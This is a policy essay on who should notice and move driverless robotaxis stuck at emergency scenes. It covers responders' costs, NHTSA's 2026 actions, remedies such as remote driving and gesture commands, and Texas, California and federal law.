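Cities and robotaxi companies disagree about who should have to notice a stuck car and who should then have to move it, most sharply when a police officer or firefighter ends up driving it. Even a perfect record of who noticed each stuck car first would not settle either question.

On August 30, 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, highway patrol officers were escorting stranded drivers back the wrong way to the nearest exit. A Waymo with one passenger tried to keep driving south, then pulled onto the shoulder and had to reverse. An officer phoned Waymo, which authorized him to drive the car. He drove it off the freeway and left it in a commuter parking lot, and Waymo later arranged a tow.

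Waymo probably doesn't deserve much blame for this. Few people would want an automated car to decide on its own to drive the wrong way on a freeway, and an officer at the scene could judge the danger better than a remote assistant. But the officer was also supposed to be managing traffic around a fire, and he presumably needed a ride back to his own car afterward.

Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo* describes an empty Waymo that Deputy Constable Jonathan Banda found sideways in the road. More than 100 firefighters were converging on a nearby apartment building where an explosion had killed three people. Banda's body camera recorded him shouting at the car and grabbing at its steering wheel, then pressing the rider support button and waiting more than a minute for an answer. He eventually drove the car away. Banda used a channel meant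 mainly for passengers, so his wait is poor evidence about Waymo's police hotline. The incident does suggest that Waymo's training for first responders had not reached him, or that he couldn't recall it under pressure.

### The cities' argument

At San Francisco's hearing on the December blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency director, and other officials complained that stuck cars turn first responders into "default roadside assistance", KQED reported. Their argument has three premises:

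- Companies can foresee that their cars will get stuck during emergencies and big events.
- Clearing the cars takes responders away from other duties.
- The company earns the fares while the public pays for the help.

If all of these are true, it seems fair that the company should arrange and pay for both the noticing and the moving.

#### Could the companies see it coming?

The easiest premise to defend is that the problem was foreseeable. San Francisco's agencies described it to California's regulators in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* in August 2023, more than two years before the blackout. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* reports that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency planning for transport systems. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, also called for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval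 crews. At least the last two problems occurred in San Francisco during the blackout.

Companies often call such incidents edge cases, meaning rare situations that nobody prepared the software for. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, said in The Star that some of them are "not necessarily edge cases for transportation". For example, it is normal for tens of thousands of people to leave a festival on a weekend in a big city.

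A company can keep people on duty to deal with stuck cars even though no one could have predicted that a particular Waymo would come upon a particular fire on I-280. Fire departments keep crews on duty without knowing which building will burn.

#### How much time do responders lose?

Moving stuck cars probably doesn't add up to much work for first responders. Residents and officials had complained to Austin about 172 Waymo incidents between July 2024 and early March 2026, or about nine a month, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Many of those incidents presumably never involved a responder. Responders who do get involved don't always drive the car. Carroll testified that police helped clear Waymos from at least four intersections during the blackout, and Futurism notes that this sometimes meant calling the company or a tow truck.

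When responders have to deal with a stuck car matters far more than how many hours they spend on it. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Bloomberg that people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Transport Topics, *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). If a fire engine carries four people and one has to deal with a robotaxi, only three are left to handle the emergency.

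Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, told the hearing that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely. But they can't always reach the company by phone, and sometimes the remote staff can't move the car. The firefighters then lose time both calling and moving the car.

#### Does the public pay?

Smith thinks so. He wrote that responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

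The police also help human drivers for free, by pushing stalled cars to the curb and directing traffic around breakdowns. But a human driver usually stays with the car and can steer it while somebody pushes. A driver who refuses to move for an ambulance can also be fined on the spot.

Cities could bill the company for responders' time. Suppose responders in one city deal with 300 stuck robotaxis a year, each case takes two people 15 minutes, and each person's time costs $100 an hour. The bill would be $15,000 a year. This would end the subsidy, but it wouldn't give a company with thousands of cars much reason to change anything. A charge that reflected the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrived late would have to be far higher, and would be much harder to calculate.

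### The companies' case

Waymo can argue that responders rarely have to move its cars because it pays other people to do it. By its own count, roadside crews and tow trucks handled all but two of the 64 retrievals during the blackout. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, told the New York Times that Waymo had a team in place for the July 4 fireworks that could take manual control of stuck cars. Waymo's online course with the GHSA, the association of state road safety offices, is also meant for tow-truck operators, who do much of the moving.

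Letting responders help can also be faster. A roadside crew five miles away needs 12 minutes to arrive at 25 miles per hour, while the episode in Austin lasted under three minutes, according to Waymo. Captain Christa Stedman of the local emergency medical service said the officer had followed established protocol and the delay had no significant effect on patient care (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). When somebody capable is already beside the car, it makes little sense to have everyone wait for an employee just because the company ought to do the work.

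The safety record is the strongest part of the case. Waymo says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If a serious crash occupies eight responders for an hour, preventing it saves as much time as one officer would spend on 32 stuck cars at 15 minutes each. A city could therefore lose some responder time to stuck robotaxis and still save much more through prevented crashes.

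According to the Live in the Future blog post *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, Waymo also says that its cars meet active emergency vehicles about 50,000 times a week in California alone. Most of these encounters must go well, or the cities would complain far more. Many are probably easy, such as an ambulance passing in the opposite direction. Still, if only one in 10,000 went badly, there would be about 260 bad encounters a year. A fleet five times as large would have about 1,300 at the same failure rate.

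These arguments work well against a ban on robotaxis but are less convincing as an answer to Carroll. Waymo's crash record would be just as good if it hired more roadside crews, so the record is no reason for the fire department to do the crews' work. Preventing crashes saves time throughout the year, but stuck cars tend to accumulate on the nights when responders are busiest. Training also takes up responders' time. If each of the 35,000 people Waymo has trained spent an hour on it, the total would be about 17 years of one person's full-time work, some of it paid for by the public.

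Officers should be allowed to drive a stuck car because a person at the scene can move it sooner. That doesn't mean officers should be responsible for noticing the car, or that the city should bear the cost. It might be reasonable to require the company to detect the problem and send help every time, let responders step in when they are quicker, and have the company pay when they do.

### NHTSA's call to action

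Federal regulators were slow to treat blocked roads as a safety problem. At a public forum in March 2026, NHTSA called cars that stop in a lane for no apparent reason "odd and annoying" and distinguished such stops from unsafe behavior.

The tone had changed by July 8, when Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless systems that their cars put the public at risk if they can't deal safely with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He cited cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this inability a "functional insufficiency", said these were not edge cases, and told developers to focus their resources on fixing it at once. The agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

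Morrison therefore made the car responsible for noticing. The letter says little about who should move a car that is already stuck.

NHTSA's letter is not a rule. Kara Fischer, who advises on transportation law at Holland & Knight, points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) that it names no company and sets no performance standard. Axios reported in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* that NHTSA had not opened an investigation when the letter went out, and that it was unclear how the agency would punish a company. Waymo declined to comment.

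#### What came of the meetings

On July 30, Morrison told an industry conference in *SAE ATS Keynote* that several companies were presenting their plans to NHTSA, starting that morning. He called the talks so far "fruitful" and said that one developer, which he did not name, had responded with a recall. In August an NHTSA spokesperson confirmed that the agency had met with several developers. Neither NHTSA nor the companies seem to have published the promises made, so there is no way to check whether they have been kept.

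The agency has also started two slower projects. One is new voluntary guidance, with chapters on emergency responders and remote assistance, to replace a 2017 document. NHTSA will take comments on it for a year. The other is a set of tests for how well automated vehicles drive, which it is developing with the standards body SAE. Morrison wants the first competency standards within a year and the whole project finished within three, and he has said he aims to complete binding requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Waymo expands as planned, its fleet may more than quadruple before any federal test of how its cars behave around fire engines takes effect.

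### Four ways to shift the work

Companies have at least four options for dealing with stuck cars, and these differ in who still has to notice the problem. Axios wrote about only two, saying that companies would have to either improve their technology or hire more remote staff.

| Remedy | Who notices | Who moves the car | Needs a phone network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster human channels | A person at the scene | The ADS with advice from staff, or a responder | Yes |
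| Cars that recognize emergencies | The ADS | The ADS | No |
| Remote movement | The ADS or a person at the scene | A remote employee | Yes |
| Direct instruction by voice or gesture | A person at the scene | The ADS | No |

#### Faster human channels

California already requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, wants to extend this rule nationwide. According to Fischer, Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would give companies 90 days after it becomes law to set up a 24-hour hotline with the same time limit. Officials could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Unlike Morrison's letter, the bill includes civil penalties for violations.

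This remedy is the cheapest and quickest to introduce because it mainly requires staff and phones. The objection is that it speeds up a step responders should not have to take. Someone still has to notice the car, find the right number and explain the situation, as San Francisco's agencies complained in 2023. They argued that eye contact, gestures and conversation with a driver are much faster than the companies' substitutes. An officer can wave a human driver aside in a couple of seconds, so even a call that staff answer instantly is slower.

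#### Cars that recognize emergencies themselves

The remedy Morrison asked for, a car that detects flares and turns around on its own, would reduce the burden most because nobody would have to help the car. But companies keep announcing fixes that turn out not to work well enough.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the fix clearly didn't end the problem. But the fleet was growing and people may have become more alert to the problem, so the fix may still have had some effect.

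Waymo took its cars off freeways after incidents in construction zones in the spring, worked on a fix and returned in late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, then three on November 9. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways.

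The other recall that Rivers describes covered all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, because they could stop for an officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. In one way this is worse than ignoring the signal, because an officer who sees the car stop may turn away to wave cross traffic through instead of jumping back. Waymo had already corrected the software when it filed the recall, which is encouraging, but the school bus case is a reason to wait for results.

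Better recognition also can't help when a car has stopped for another reason, such as a dead battery or a fault, so some cars will always need somebody else to move them.

#### Remote movement

When a car can't get itself unstuck, a remote employee could drive it. Tesla allows this at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a car at up to 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 its staff had used it only in training.

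Waymo's tool, at 2 miles per hour, and Tesla's, at 10, are both fast enough to clear a lane. Moving a car 60 feet takes about 20 seconds with Waymo's and about 4 seconds with Tesla's. Neither would have helped much on I-280 if the exit was a mile back, because the trip would have taken half an hour with Waymo's tool and six minutes with Tesla's.

After the blackout, Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made. Remote movement also avoids this problem, because the employee drives the car directly and doesn't need the ADS to accept a suggestion.

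The speeds are low because the car keeps moving during the signal delay, and firefighters, hoses and injured people may all be within a few feet of it. With a delay of about 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 miles per hour moves more than 4 feet before it can respond, even if the employee reacts instantly. At 2 miles per hour, it moves less than a foot.

Faster remote driving is possible. Tandon and colleagues describe commercial services in which an operator sits at a wheel and pedals with a 360-degree view, hears the street through a headset and uses several phone networks at once. But they warn about delays and lost connections. A system that depends on phone networks may also fail at the same time as the traffic lights. Each remote driver can move only one car at a time, so a jam of 50 would still take a while to clear.

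It is a little surprising that Waymo had never used its tool for moving cars remotely on a real street. The company may worry that using it would undermine its claim that remote staff only advise the cars. It may also have found that advising the car or having an officer move it was always quicker. But if a fire crew is waiting and advice has failed, having remote staff move the car slowly to the curb seems better than asking a firefighter to get in and move it.

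#### Cars that take instructions

Tandon and colleagues propose letting people at the scene instruct the car directly. They reviewed public reports of driverless vehicles that had stopped badly or ignored people, including about ten robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. They concluded that stopping is a poor response when a human is trying to direct traffic. A car that could follow "pull over at the curb", or an officer's wave, could get out of the way without a phone call.

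Some of the technology for directing driverless cars by gesture or speech exists. In one study cited in the paper, software recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision. Researchers have also built datasets that link spoken instructions to street scenes, and have used them to train models that plan a path from a sentence. According to the paper, TÜV SÜD's review found that some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures.

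Even at 97% accuracy per signal, a car would read three signals in a row from an officer correctly only 91% of the time, if the errors are independent. The researchers also ran the tests in controlled conditions with a small set of standard gestures. Smoke, darkness or an officer half hidden behind a fire engine would make the task much harder. Tandon and colleagues report that newer vision-language models still interpret pedestrians' gestures poorly.

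A more serious objection is that the car has to identify whose directions to follow. Suppose a car passes 1,000 people who are waving, pointing or hailing a cab for every officer who is directing it. If the software mistakes 1% of them for officers, it will register ten false instructions for each real one. Some people would also impersonate officers, and could do so with a cheap reflective vest.

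Tandon and colleagues propose that the software estimate its confidence in what a gesture means and in whether the person making it has authority, and that it check whether an instruction is lawful and safe before following it. The required confidence could also depend on the instruction. Anyone can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so obeying a stranger who signals "stop" gives that person little new power. Pulling ahead 20 feet into a clear space is also fairly harmless. But driving through a red light or the wrong way down a street can be dangerous, so a car should probably do that only when its confidence that the person is an officer is very high, or when an employee has confirmed the instruction.

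With those limits, direct instruction looks like the best remedy for cases such as Austin and Dallas, where somebody was shouting at the car within seconds and the ADS couldn't use what they said. It also works when the phones are down. People would still have to notice the stuck car, so direct instruction would reduce the cities' burden but not remove it.

### Texas, California and federal law

Texas tightened its rules in June 2026, after robotaxis blocked first responders there. Companies now need a license and an emergency response plan, and the state has more power to oversee their fleets, EMS1 reports. An earlier project led by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute had found gaps in policy and in responders' knowledge, and produced guides to recognizing and dealing with automated vehicles.

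Writing an emergency plan makes a company think about who will answer the phone and who will fetch the car. But the plan only describes what the company intends to do, so its value depends on whether Texas checks how the company responds in real emergencies and is willing to act against its license.

California went further by requiring particular equipment, and federal law may preempt, or override, such rules. Inside Global Tech raises this doubt about the two-way voice device and the visual indicator that automated driving is on. Once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can't keep a different standard for it. There seems to be no federal standard for voice devices yet, so that requirement may be fairly safe for now. The indicator requirement could be more likely to be preempted if the indicator is an exterior light, because a federal standard already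 governs vehicle lighting.

Like California's hotline rule, Texas's license and plan are probably safer from federal preemption because they don't dictate the car's design. Congress could still override both states. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary national program with "preemptive authority" to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a company that joined the program might escape some state duties.

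The needs of first responders are also a good argument for national rules. Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told PERF, a police research organization, that vehicles and procedures differ between companies. One standard way to stop and move any robotaxi would be easier to remember than several. Mullin's bill would require NHTSA to set minimum standards within two years for how the cars must support responders. San Francisco's mayor, who backs the bill, wants the standards to cover how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi, which California's manual override rule doesn't cover.

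Federal law could remove the state rules before it puts anything in their place. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* argues that state and federal rules should draw on the experience of cities where the cars already operate. California cities have little formal power over robotaxis, so a weak federal law could leave them with even less protection than they have now.

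Federal policy is also making it harder for responders to help. On July 30, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years without manual controls. It has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will drive, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. Passengers have no use for a pedal, but the companies' argument that an officer at the scene can move a stuck car fastest works only if the car has a steering wheel. As more cars are built without one, crews will have to push stuck cars unless companies get better at moving them remotely or making them follow instructions.
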